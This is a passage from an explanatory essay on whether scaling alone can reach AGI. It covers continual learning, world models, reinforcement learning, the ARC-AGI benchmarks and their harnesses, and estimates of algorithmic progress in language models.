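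Hassabis agrees that the problem is unsolved. In Kantrowitz's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs* (2026), he said that a Google feature giving its Gemini assistant access to a user's personal data was baby steps, and that ideally the model itself would change over time. DeepMind's AlphaZero programs kept building on what they had learned, but only in games, and he doesn't know whether their techniques will work in messier settings. In StationLM's *How to Build the Future* (2026), the transcript of an April interview, he said that the brain integrates new knowledge with old by replaying important episodes during sleep. DeepMind borrowed this idea in 2013 for DQN, a program that learned to play Atari games partly by replaying its successes many times.

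Meanwhile, developers put whatever the model needs to remember into its context. Amodei said models adapt well within a context of a million tokens, and that only the demands of inference prevent longer ones. If a job produced 30,000 tokens of documents and messages a day, a million tokens would hold about a month of it, and 15 million would hold 500 days, by which time most new employees have learned their jobs.

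Hassabis compared this practice to using duct tape. The model keeps unimportant and mistaken material too, and finding the relevant item takes computation even when the memory is perfect. A million tokens also covers only about 20 minutes of live video. A transformer's attention mechanism compares every token in the context with every other, so a context ten times as long takes about a hundred times as many comparisons. In *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*, Dubach cites mathematical work by Duman Keles and colleagues on this quadratic growth, and argues that more compute or better data cannot remove it. A developer can avoid much of this computation by having the model write notes in files and read back only the relevant parts.

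Whether notes are enough probably depends on the job. A note can record that a client likes short reports, but a skilled worker also knows many things that nobody has managed to write down. Hassabis thinks AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) can't handle whole tasks partly because they lack continual learning and so don't adapt to their surroundings. Amodei told the columnist Ross Douthat in February 2026 that he doubted continual learning was necessary, but added that nobody knows yet. He also suggested that leaving it out might be a way to keep AI systems safe. Employers' experience will eventually settle much of this, because if agents with fixed parameters and good notes take over entire jobs, those jobs didn't require continual learning.

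### Predicting the physical world

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, was Meta's chief AI scientist, and now chairs the start-up AMI Labs. In LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026), he named three limitations of language models. First, they try to predict every detail of their training data, which doesn't work for the physical world. Second, they lack a world model, a system that predicts the next state of the world from its present state and an imagined action. Third, they depend on experts to write example answers for them to learn from. Writing these answers becomes ridiculously expensive as the range of questions grows, and there are always unusual questions they don't cover, on which a system that had seemed brilliant gives nonsense.

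Prediction is manageable in text because the number of possible next tokens is limited. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can assign a probability to each one. A small video frame of 256 by 256 pixels, with 256 levels for each of three colours, has 256^196,608 possible versions, a number with more than 470,000 digits. Nobody knows how to compute a useful probability distribution over so many frames. Much of what appears in the next frame, such as the exact movement of leaves in the wind, also can't be predicted from earlier frames. Some developers cut images into small squares and treat each square like a word, but LeCun says this doesn't work very well.

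His alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. Let x be the part of a video that the system sees, and y the part it has to predict. An encoder E turns each part into a list of numbers, called its representation, and a predictor P estimates the second representation from the first. Training reduces the difference between the prediction and the real thing:

error = ‖P(E(x)) − E(y)‖²

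The system never has to reconstruct the pixels of y, so the encoder can drop whatever is unpredictable. But the encoder could also give the same output for every video, a failure LeCun calls collapse. The prediction error would then be zero even though the system had learned nothing. The training method therefore has to make the encoder preserve as much information as it can while keeping the representation predictable.

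LeCun thinks scientists do something similar. The ideal gas law predicts a gas's pressure from its volume, temperature and quantity, without using the position and speed of every molecule. Likewise, the planets' occasional backward motion across the sky is much easier to explain if Earth is a planet circling the Sun than if it is stationary. He would stack several such representations, with higher levels discarding more detail so that they can predict further ahead.

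Given a desired state as its goal, a planner can then use the predictor to test different sequences of actions and pick the one whose predicted outcome is closest to that state. According to LeCun, planning this way lets people deal with situations they have never faced, while a language model needs training for each kind of situation.

The evidence for JEPA is encouraging but narrow. Transformer reports that a robot running V-JEPA 2, Meta's version of the design for video, learned to move particular objects on command without having seen them before, which is the sort of transfer the design should produce. It adds that simulating actions in advance works only for fairly short, specific tasks so far. AMI Labs hopes to extend the method to abstract cause and effect, which would cover goals such as launching a product in a new market. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses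 a new approach to AI* (2026) reports LeCun as saying that within five years researchers might at best be convinced they were on a good path to human intelligence.

Hassabis also considers world models essential, because AI systems will need them to make long-term plans in the real world, but he disagrees with LeCun about how to build them. Google's video generator Veo produces 10 to 20 seconds of realistic footage, which he takes as a sign that it has learned some intuitive physics, though not fully accurately. He plans to merge such abilities into Gemini. If he is right, an existing company could build world models by extending its present methods, without adopting JEPA.

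Claims about what text cannot teach call for caution, because language models have learned more from it than some researchers expected. LeCun admits he was surprised that such a simple form of prediction worked so well on text. In a Stanford conversation that McDowell (2026) published, Hassabis said he hadn't expected a system to learn language from the internet without acting in the world through robots or simulations. He now suspects that language reflects more of the physical world than linguists thought, and that people who rate a model's answers pass on some of their own experience of that world.

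LeCun also told his audience at Brown that almost no current agents can predict the outcome of their actions, which he called a very bad way to act. The criticism applies most strongly where mistakes are serious or permanent. A coding agent can often do without prediction because it can run a program, read the error message and try again, but a robot carrying glassware needs to predict what its actions will do. When LeCun describes language models as working without any search, he means what he calls pure language models. He acknowledges that some newer systems generate many candidate solutions and use a separate network to pick the best.

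### Learning from experience instead of human text

Sutton is sceptical of language models, although supporters of scaling often cite his *The Bitter Lesson*. Patel, who had interviewed Sutton the year before, paraphrased his objection when speaking to Amodei. The objection was that a system with the true core of human learning wouldn't need billions of dollars' worth of data and computing, plus specially built practice environments, to learn to use Excel or a web browser. On this view, the fact that companies build in these skills one by one suggests that they are scaling the wrong thing.

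Sutton and David Silver, who led DeepMind's AlphaGo project, want systems to learn mainly from the consequences of their own actions. Sutton and Andrew Barto described one of the basic techniques, temporal difference learning, in the 1980s. The system keeps an estimate V(s) of how well things will turn out from a situation s. After one action it receives a reward r, which may be zero, and finds itself in a new situation s′. It then corrects the earlier estimate:

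V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

α sets the size of the correction, and γ sets the weight given to later rewards. Suppose a chess program estimates its chance of winning at 0.6, loses a piece, and then estimates it at 0.3. If α is 0.1 and γ is 1, the program at once lowers its estimate for the earlier position to 0.57. This is one way to learn the kind of value function Sutskever has in mind. The brain's dopamine system appears to use the same algorithm, though neuroscientists discovered this only after Sutton and Barto had described the algorithm.

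The best argument for learning from experience is that it can go beyond what people already know. AlphaGo found strategies that human players had missed in more than 2,000 years of Go, and its successor AlphaGo Zero learned without human games. But a game has clear rules and a definite winner, and a program can easily play it millions of times, whereas nobody can run a company or a clinical trial that often to see what works.

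Amodei replied that reinforcement learning is following the same course as pre-training. OpenAI trained GPT-1 on a narrow collection of literary text, and it generalized poorly to other kinds of text. GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the web and began to do things nobody had trained it to do. When Amodei gave it a list of houses with their sizes and prices, it continued the pattern, performing a rough linear regression. Companies likewise started reinforcement learning with mathematics competitions, then added code, and are now adding many other tasks. He said they want the model to reach the point where it generalizes, without having to cover every skill.

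Patel wasn't fully persuaded. He asked why companies bother to teach models individual programs such as Slack if models can already learn on the fly within a long context. Amodei explained why a company might want many varied tasks, but not how far the learning will spread. He is least certain about work whose results are hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like the gene-editing tool CRISPR, or writing a novel. He said models already generalize substantially from checkable tasks to uncheckable ones, and he gives a 90% chance that within ten years AI will amount to "a country of geniuses in a data center". Anthropic's plans depend on that generalization, so evidence from outside the company would carry more weight.

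### Explicit symbolic reasoning

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in 2022 that scaling would not lead to AGI and that the field needed new architectures. He favours systems that combine neural networks with symbols and rules. Rules are useful because they cover every case. Someone who knows the procedure for addition can add numbers of any length. A neural network that has learned addition from examples may do well on familiar lengths but fail on longer ones, because nothing in its training forces it to learn the general procedure.

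Hassabis, a former chess prodigy, gave an example of what can go wrong without an explicit procedure. When he plays chess against Gemini, he can read its reasoning. Gemini sometimes identifies a move as a blunder, fails to find a better one, and plays the blunder anyway. A conventional chess program compares the moves it has examined and plays the one with the best score. Hassabis thinks Gemini may lack a way to inspect its own thinking, but that one or two tweaks might fix the problem.

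Purely symbolic systems have a poor record. In the 1970s, researchers asked doctors how they recognized bacterial infections and turned the answers into hundreds of if-then rules. The program could contain only what the doctors could put into words. Hybrids have done much better. AlphaGo combined neural networks with a systematic search through possible moves. Hassabis counts it as a hybrid, or "neuro-symbolic", system, along with AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. In both, the neural network did the learning. Hassabis thinks a system with a lot of hard-coded knowledge couldn't count as AGI, because learning is close to what intelligence means.

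Language models can also use symbolic tools without any change to their architecture. For example, a model can write a program to do an exact calculation, or submit a proof to software that checks each step. Marcus could fairly say that this confirms the need for symbols. A supporter of scaling could answer that the symbols are in the tools, and that a larger model will use them better. Their disagreement would mostly be about whether symbols or scale deserve the credit, since they would agree on what works.

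### How many ideas may be missing

In early 2026 a student audience asked Altman which undervalued part of AI resembled OpenAI in its early days. He bet that researchers would find another architecture that improved on the transformer as much as the transformer had improved on the LSTM, an older kind of network that read text one word at a time. He added that AI models were now smart enough to help find it. Marcus publicized the remark that March in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, calling it a significant retreat from Altman's claim 14 months earlier that OpenAI knew how to build AGI.

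But Altman did not say that AGI depends on the new architecture. He probably made the remark at TreeHacks, a student hackathon at Stanford in February. According to The Stanford Daily's *Sam Altman projects AGI development, AI integration at TreeHacks* (2026), he told the students there that anyone now in their second year would graduate into a world with AGI. At another Stanford appearance, described in The Decoder's *Sam Altman says a whole generation of researchers held AI back*, he called betting against the scaling of language models "quite misguided". He conceded that the models seem much worse than people at very long tasks that require a lot of judgement. Altman evidently expects a large improvement in method and considers present methods good enough to continue with. These views are compatible because a new architecture might reach the same abilities at a fraction of the cost.

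Hassabis is more openly undecided. He told Kantrowitz in January 2026 that scaling up existing ideas might be enough, but that if pushed he would side with those who think AGI needs one or two big innovations. In April he said his betting was "about 50-50" on whether there were one or two big ideas left to find. The unsolved problems he listed were continual learning, long-term reasoning, some aspects of memory, and consistency, since the same model can win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad and make elementary arithmetic errors. He is sure that large foundation models will be a key component of AGI, and rejects LeCun's view that they are a dead end.

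Despite his even odds, Hassabis expects AGI in about 2030, so he must think that any missing ideas will probably turn up within a few years. He also counts improvements to existing methods as scaling, which makes "scaling is enough" an easier condition to meet than if scaling meant only more compute and data. An earlier list of his, quoted in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed*, included reasoning in general, while the 2026 list includes only long-term reasoning. Reasoning models had made progress on general reasoning between the two lists.

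### Whether the work requires these abilities

AI systems may not need to learn or think as people do to match them at work. AlphaFold can only predict protein structures, but it does in seconds what used to take researchers years. Altman cites an OpenAI model that disproved a mathematical conjecture as proof that language models can produce new knowledge. LeCun argues that human intelligence isn't general either, since a $30 gadget can beat most people at chess.

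Hassabis sets a higher standard for AGI, which he defines as a system with all the cognitive abilities of people, including the most creative ones. It should be able to propose a theory like general relativity as well as solve problems that others have posed. He thinks today's systems are nowhere near that, however many open mathematical problems they solve. Most of the proposed gaps matter under this definition, but several could be irrelevant to someone who asks only whether AI can do most office work.

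This is easiest to examine in software. Amodei said in February 2026 that models wrote 90% of the code at Anthropic and some other firms, but he called this a very weak criterion, since writing code is only part of a software engineer's job. He expected models to handle the whole job within one or two years. Patel answered that he saw no surge of new software. Two months later Hassabis said that people were setting dozens of agents to work for 40 hours at a time, and that he hadn't yet seen output that justified the effort, though he expected it to come. Sutskever had been puzzled that models scored so well on tests but had only modest economic effects, and he attributed this partly to poor generalization. Slow adoption could also explain it, as Amodei believes, because large firms need legal approval and security checks before using a new tool. Economic figures alone cannot separate the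 two explanations. Separating them requires tests on problems a model could not have prepared for, which ARC-AGI was designed to provide.

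## ARC-AGI, a test meant to show that new ideas were needed

ARC-AGI is a series of puzzle tests that people can solve without preparation. François Chollet, an AI researcher, published the first version in 2019 as the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. In 2024, he and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop used it to argue publicly that AI needed new ideas, so its history is one of the few direct checks on such a claim.

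### Intelligence as efficient learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet argued that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence, because developers can raise it with enough practice data or by building knowledge of the task into the program. He defined a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skills over a range of tasks. His measure accounts for what the system knows at the start, how much practice it gets and how hard it is to generalize from that practice. If two systems start with the same knowledge and practise an unfamiliar game for an hour, the one that plays better afterwards is more intelligent by this definition.

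A fair test therefore has to control for both knowledge and practice. Chollet's test assumes only knowledge that developmental psychologists think people have from birth, such as that objects persist and other agents have goals, along with small numbers and basic geometry such as inside and outside. The puzzles contain no words, arrows or other learned symbols. He added that nobody should use such a test on AI systems with more extensive priors than these, which affects how to interpret the later scores.

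Chollet did not present this as the only correct definition. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts efficient learning as one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that intelligence can be reduced to it.

Each puzzle has a few pairs of coloured grids, with up to 30 by 30 cells and 10 colours. The same hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the solver has to apply that rule to a new grid. Here is a very simple puzzle made up in this format, with 0 for black, 3 for green and 4 for yellow:

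```
         Example 1     Example 2     Test
Input    3 3 3 0       3 3 3 0       3 3 3 3 0 3 3 3 0
         3 0 3 0       3 0 0 0       3 0 0 3 0 3 0 0 0
         3 3 3 0       3 3 3 0       3 3 3 3 0 3 3 3 0

Output   3 3 3 0       3 3 3 0       ?
         3 4 3 0       3 0 0 0
         3 3 3 0       3 3 3 0
```

In the first example, the black cell inside the green ring turns yellow. In the second, the green shape has a gap on the right, and nothing changes. The natural rule is to colour black areas yellow if green encloses them, so in the test grid the two cells inside the left-hand shape turn yellow and the open shape stays as it is. But another rule fits both examples equally well: colour a black cell yellow if all four of its neighbours are green. This rule would leave the test grid unchanged, because each of the two enclosed cells has a black neighbour. Most people would probably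 never consider it, since they already have the idea of an inside, but two examples are not enough for a solver without suitable priors.

### The claim of 2024 and OpenAI's o3

For years the best programs did badly on ARC. The winner of a 2020 contest with 913 teams solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by trying combinations of hand-written operations, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Language models did worse, with GPT-3 scoring 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o 5% in 2024. The low scores were partly by design, since ARC's creators mean every version to be "easy for humans, hard for AI", according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

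Chollet and Knoop announced a competition with more than $1 million in prizes in June 2024, when the best score on ARC-AGI was 34%. Their announcement (ARC Prize, 2024) began, "AGI progress has stalled. New ideas are needed." It said that more scale would not enable language models to learn new skills, and that the field needed architectures or algorithms that let a system learn at test time, while it works on a problem.

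The contestants reached 53.5% on the private puzzles with test-time training, which briefly retrains a model on each puzzle's examples before the model answers.

That December, a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 made a larger jump, scoring 75.7%. A second run with 172 times the compute scored 87.5%. Each attempt took about 56,000 tokens in both runs, so OpenAI used the extra compute to make 1,024 attempts per puzzle instead of 6. The larger run cost about $4,560 per puzzle at later prices, while ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) estimated that paying a person to solve one would cost roughly $5.

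Chollet considered the result a vindication. He wrote that nobody could have achieved it by putting more compute into GPT-4, and that further progress depended on new ideas. He suggested that earlier language models retrieve a memorized procedure that suits the prompt, while o3 searches through possible chains of reasoning to build a new procedure for each puzzle. He acknowledged that this was speculation, because OpenAI had not disclosed how o3 worked. OpenAI had trained the o3 preview on 75% of the public training puzzles, and ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training.

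By the end of the competition, ARC Prize had revised its founding claim to say that progress was "no longer stalled" but still needed new ideas.

### The second version

ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It kept the grids but required longer reasoning, such as applying several rules in sequence or working out what a symbol means within the puzzle. The foundation tested the puzzles on over 400 untrained people and kept those that at least two had solved. The puzzles took people about 300 seconds on average, compared with 30 for the first version.

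*ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that the o3 model OpenAI released, which differed from the preview, scored 53.0% on the first version of the test at its medium setting but 3.0% on the second. The paper treats scores below 5% as noise. By July 2026, about 16 months after the second version came out, GPT-5.6 Sol had scored more than 90% on both versions at negligible cost, according to the blogger Alberto in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on the first version and 90.4% on the second that month, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

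Scores alone hide very different costs:

| Version | System | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | o3 preview, 6 attempts | 75.7% | $26 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | o3 preview, 1,024 attempts | 87.5% | $4,560 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Pang's library of reusable concepts | 77.1% | $2.56 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | NVARC, winner of the 2025 competition | 24% | $0.20 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
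| ARC-AGI-2 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 54.2% | $15.72 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Search system using GPT-5.2 | 72.9% | $38.99 |

*Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) reports Pang's result. Pang used a language model with a library of reusable program fragments and scored slightly higher than the cheaper o3 run at a tenth of the price. ARC Prize gives the figures for NVARC, a model with only 4 billion parameters, and for Opus 4.5. The last two rows come from *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026), which attributes much of its own system's cost to failed calls to OpenAI's servers. The systems were not all tested on the same hidden puzzles, so small differences in score mean little.

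### The third version

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the static puzzles with small games on a 64-by-64 grid. Players aren't told the rules or the goal, so they have to explore, work out what the controls do, guess what counts as winning and plan how to win. Of the 135 games, 25 are public. The foundation made the 110 private games harder and gave them mostly different mechanics, so that practicing on the public games would help little.

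An AI's score on a level is (h/a)², up to a cap, where h is the number of actions a typical successful person needs to finish the level and a is the number the AI takes. Taking twice as many actions as the person scores 25%, and taking ten times as many scores 1%. Later levels count for more, so the first level of a five-level game contributes only a fifteenth of the total. A model that finished only the first level of every game, taking three times as many actions as the person, would score 0.7%.

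This formula pushes weak performance close to zero, which helps explain steep rises in scores. The best model at release scored below 1%. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported a top score of 0.37%, from Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, with the second-best of ten human players as the baseline. The foundation's April revision used a more typical player as the baseline and put Claude Opus 4.6 first with 0.50%.

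The foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation accepted it only if at least two of them completed every level, so an average person would not necessarily complete them all. OpenAI later estimated from the game logs that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose little at first. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, and Claude Opus 4.8 then reached 1.5%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September. These scores are not perfectly comparable. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* says the foundation rewrote its instructions to invite models to carry notes forward, but did not retest six earlier models because that would have cost about $40,000.

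### What a harness is, and why one model got two scores

A harness is the software that connects a model to a task. It controls what the model sees at each step, what it can remember and which tools it can use. Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness and 99.9% on the same day with another harness, the Provider Adapter.

The difference is mostly in what the model remembers. With the Standard harness, which treats every company's models alike, a model can keep notes in the visible reply it writes each turn, but it loses its private reasoning. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued that GPT-5.6 Sol therefore had to work out the game again after every action. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once a conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI preserved the private reasoning and summarized old messages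 instead of deleting them, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used a sixth as many output tokens. The Provider Adapter makes the same two changes.

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* emphasizes that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even with its reasoning setting turned off. That is 34 points higher than its score with maximum reasoning on the Standard harness. Oddly, Astra did better on the Standard harness with reasoning off (35.2%) than at the low setting (17.5%), which also suggests that memory was the problem. Perhaps without private reasoning it did more of its work in its visible replies, and so could keep more of that work.

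Chollet accepts general settings that every customer can use but rejects harnesses built for the benchmark, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. The foundation had good reason to worry about such harnesses. With one that Duke University researchers developed on three public games, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. Astra's adapter contains no game-specific help, so its 99.9% is a real result. But the fair comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% is Astra's 62.7%.

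Astra's runs on the 55 semi-private games, which the foundation keeps off the web but has to send to companies' servers, cost $26,098 with the Standard harness (about $475 per game) and $18,817 with the adapter (about $342 per game). The foundation paid people about $13 per attempt, plus $5 for each game they completed. But with the adapter at maximum reasoning, Astra took fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* acknowledges that the foundation had expected action efficiency to keep distinguishing people from AI.

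### New ideas, more scale or targeted practice

ARC Prize credits a new idea with the breakthrough on the first version of ARC-AGI. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, language models without test-time reasoning still did poorly on those puzzles in March 2026, despite the growth in pre-training since 2019. This is good evidence that more pre-training alone was not enough. The Tiny Recursive Model, a specialized network with only 7 million parameters, scored 45% on the same puzzles, compared with 5% for GPT-4o, so a suitable method can make up for a much smaller size.

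The founding claim was less accurate about timing. In June 2024, ARC Prize said progress had stalled, and three months later OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1. The foundation's own history traces o1 to earlier internal projects called Q* and Strawberry, so OpenAI was already developing the missing idea when ARC Prize made its claim. o3's result came only six months after that announcement, but five years after the puzzles were published.

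It is much less clear that the later versions required further discoveries. Companies already had reasoning models when ARC-AGI-2 appeared and could improve them through more reinforcement learning, more inference compute and better engineering. The foundation also believes that models had, intentionally or not, overfitted the first two versions. A company can have a model invent and solve millions of similar puzzles, check the solutions with a program, and train on the reasoning that succeeded. As evidence of overfitting, the foundation cites Gemini 3 Deep Think, which used ARC's colour names for the numbers in a grid although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. This shows that the model knew the format, but not that training on similar puzzles explains its score.

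Similar doubts apply to Opus 5. ARC Prize attributed the model's lead on ARC-AGI-3 to stronger logical reasoning, which does not explain what produced the improvement. Anthropic has not explained the gain either, and it developed the model after the game format became public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 far less on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of one familiar kind of game before its first move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern is consistent with training on data from the genre. But Witness is one person's benchmark, and its results cannot show what Anthropic trained on.

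Most plausibly, the discovery of reasoning training made the puzzles solvable, and companies then scaled it up and probably trained their models on similar material. That would explain why models beat each new version faster than the one before.

### Whether the scores measure what Chollet defined

Sceptics can draw a stronger objection from Chollet's 2019 definition than from any individual score. He wanted to measure skill relative to prior knowledge and experience, but ARC Prize cannot see how much a company's model practised beforehand. Counting actions measures only what happens within a game. A model trained on a million similar games may need few actions for the same reason an experienced player does, and by Chollet's definition that would reflect its training rather than its intelligence.

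The puzzles may also be too narrow. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that the benchmark could measure aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle instead of general intelligence. ARC Prize itself says Astra's results are not proof of AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals while the real world is more complex and open-ended.

A correct answer may not show that a model has found the rule. In the example above, a model could fill the enclosed cells correctly and still fail when the shape is larger or has a different colour. *PotARCin* (2026) therefore returns to the nearly saturated first version of ARC-AGI to test whether a model that has solved a puzzle can apply the same rule to closely related puzzles.

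These objections are reasonable, but they can also make it impossible to disprove the claim that new ideas were needed. A model's failure can be taken as evidence that an idea is missing, and its success as evidence that the idea has arrived or that the test measured the wrong thing. The foundation describes the gap between AI and people as a moving target by definition. Chollet did offer a stopping point in 2024, when he said that AGI will have arrived once nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. But the foundation is now considering tests of recursive self-improvement and open-ended innovation, which ordinary people don't find easy either.

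Low scores can also mislead. GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8% seemed to show that it lacked the ability to explore and learn, but much of the problem on the public games disappeared when OpenAI let the model keep its own reasoning. Researchers have to rule out a poor interface, too little compute and a lack of practice before they conclude that a failure calls for a discovery.

Some experiments would help separate these explanations. A company could train two copies of a model with equal compute, giving one reinforcement learning for reasoning and the other more pre-training, and compare them on puzzles that neither had practised. If the copy with more pre-training did as well, the new method would have been unnecessary. The company could also retrain a leading model without any ARC-like material. A large fall in the score would suggest that the original score came from targeted practice, while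 a small fall would suggest a more general ability. Outsiders can't run either experiment on a frontier model, but after a model's release they can write games in an unfamiliar format and test the model on them once, before anyone trains on them.

Someone who claims that an idea is missing could also predict which ability current methods will fail to produce, up to what amount of compute and by what date. ARC Prize came close in 2024 when it said that more scale would not teach language models new skills, but it did not say whether reinforcement learning on an existing language model would count as more scale or as a new algorithm. People still disagree about that.

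## How much past progress came from new methods

Several groups have tried to measure how much new methods have improved language models in general, not just on ARC-AGI puzzles. They usually measure algorithmic progress, the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. A researcher chooses the level, finds the least compute that reached it in each of two years, and takes the ratio. If a test score took 10^24 operations in 2023 and 10^23 in 2025, efficiency rose tenfold in two years, or by a factor of about 3.2 per year.

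In 2020, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown rebuilt 15 popular image recognition models and found that matching AlexNet's performance took 44 times less compute in 2019 than in 2012, which means the compute required had halved about every 16 months. But the result depends on the performance level chosen. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out that an easy target makes new methods look unimportant, because old methods can reach it with a little more compute. With a hard target, the old methods might need an almost unlimited amount, so nearly all the progress is attributed to new methods.

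### Ten years of language models

In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues fitted a single formula to 231 models from 2012 to 2023 instead of relying on one target. Each model had a published or newly measured score for predicting text from Wikipedia or the Penn Treebank, a collection that researchers had used for many years.

The team started from the Chinchilla formula, in which error falls as parameters and training data grow. They assumed that each parameter and each token became more useful at a steady exponential rate, so that a billion parameters in 2020 were as useful as a larger number in 2015. They compared about 90 versions of this model by how well each predicted results left out of the fit. In their preferred version, the compute needed to reach a given error halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.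 That is a gain of about 2.7 times a year, which later work rounds to 3.

Extended to cover 2014 to 2023, the estimates imply that better methods were worth up to 22,000 times more compute. Compute grew about a millionfold over the same period. Multiplying the two gives a 22-billionfold growth in effective compute, which is the compute a developer using 2014 methods would have needed for the same result. On a logarithmic scale, where multiplied factors add, compute supplied 58% of that growth and methods 42%.

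The same calculation works for yearly rates. Suppose training compute grows 5-fold a year and efficiency grows 3-fold. Effective compute then grows 15-fold, and methods account for ln 3 / ln 15, or 41%, of that growth. If efficiency instead grows 6-fold a year, effective compute grows 30-fold and methods account for ln 6 / ln 30, or 53%. So a twofold disagreement about efficiency growth is enough to change which factor contributed more.

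Ho and colleagues also estimated the shares directly from the fall in prediction error, using Shapley values, which average a factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could have changed. More parameters and data accounted for 60 to 95% of the improvement, and better algorithms for 5 to 40%. For example, about 81% of the improvement between a 2012 network and GPT-3 came from scale. The transformer alone was equivalent to 7.2 times more compute, or nearly two years of progress, though the uncertainty interval ran from 3.3 to 45.7 times.

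The paper lists several of its own weaknesses. No two models in the data differ by a factor of 22,000 in efficiency. Developers adopted new methods and bought more compute at the same time, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. The formula also cannot distinguish better text from better use of the same text. Parker Whitfill later criticized the assumption that all laboratories had equally good methods at any given time. If the better-funded laboratories also had better methods, some of the apparent progress over time is a difference between laboratories, and the true rate could be as much as nine times slower.

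### Estimates from one to sixty times a year

The statistical method behind Epoch AI's Capabilities Index offers another way to separate methods from compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first estimated how much capability a model gains from compute alone. They used three generations of Meta's Llama models, because the models within a generation share a training recipe and differ mainly in compute. They attributed whatever compute did not explain to better methods:

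yearly efficiency gain = exp(Δb / k)

Here k is the capability gained per unit of log compute, and Δb is the capability that leading models gained in a year beyond what their compute explains. The yearly gain is exp(Δb/k), which is about 6 times when k = 0.168 and Δb = 0.297. Because k is in the exponent, small errors in it change the result a lot. The estimate was 4 times a year using the Llama 2 models and 20 using the Llama 3.1 models. The team distrusted the higher figure but had no strong reason to exclude it, and their full range was 1 to 50.

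| Efficiency gain per year | Where the figure comes from | Methods' share if compute grows 5 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low end of the 2025 range | 0% |
| 3 | The 2024 estimate, rounded | 41% |
| 6 | Central 2025 estimate | 53% |
| 50 | High end of the 2025 range | 71% |

A reader who trusts the 2025 paper can therefore believe that methods contributed nothing or that they contributed most of the growth.

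Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, gives even higher estimates in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). He measured catch-up progress, which is how quickly the compute needed to reach a level of capability falls after some model first reaches it. For models released between 2023 and 2025, the median across capability levels was a fall by a factor of 16 a year, and an average weighted by his own judgement was a factor of about 60.

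The rates for individual levels ranged from 2.1 to about 30,000 times a year, and the highest was based on six record-setting models released within seven months. Lines fitted over such short periods can give absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold drop every month would compound to 5^12, or about 244 million, times a year. A commenter on the full version of Scher's post suspected that two models known for using compute inefficiently had driven the result. When Scher removed them, the weighted average fell to 44 and the median stayed at 16. He forecast a rate of 20 for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

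Catching up is easier than advancing the frontier, partly because of distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's performance with 3% of the compute. That is a more than thirtyfold reduction if we count only the small model's training, but it was impossible before the larger model existed. Scher's figures are therefore better evidence of how quickly competitors will be able to copy a capability than of how quickly anyone will reach a new one.

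Some estimates agree near the middle of the range. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares the 2024 estimate with a guess by Dario Amodei of about 4x a year and an estimate of about 3x a year based on falling prices for open models. Anson Ho, the lead author of the 2024 and 2025 papers, now guesses 10x a year if he includes reasoning and other later stages of training, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x.

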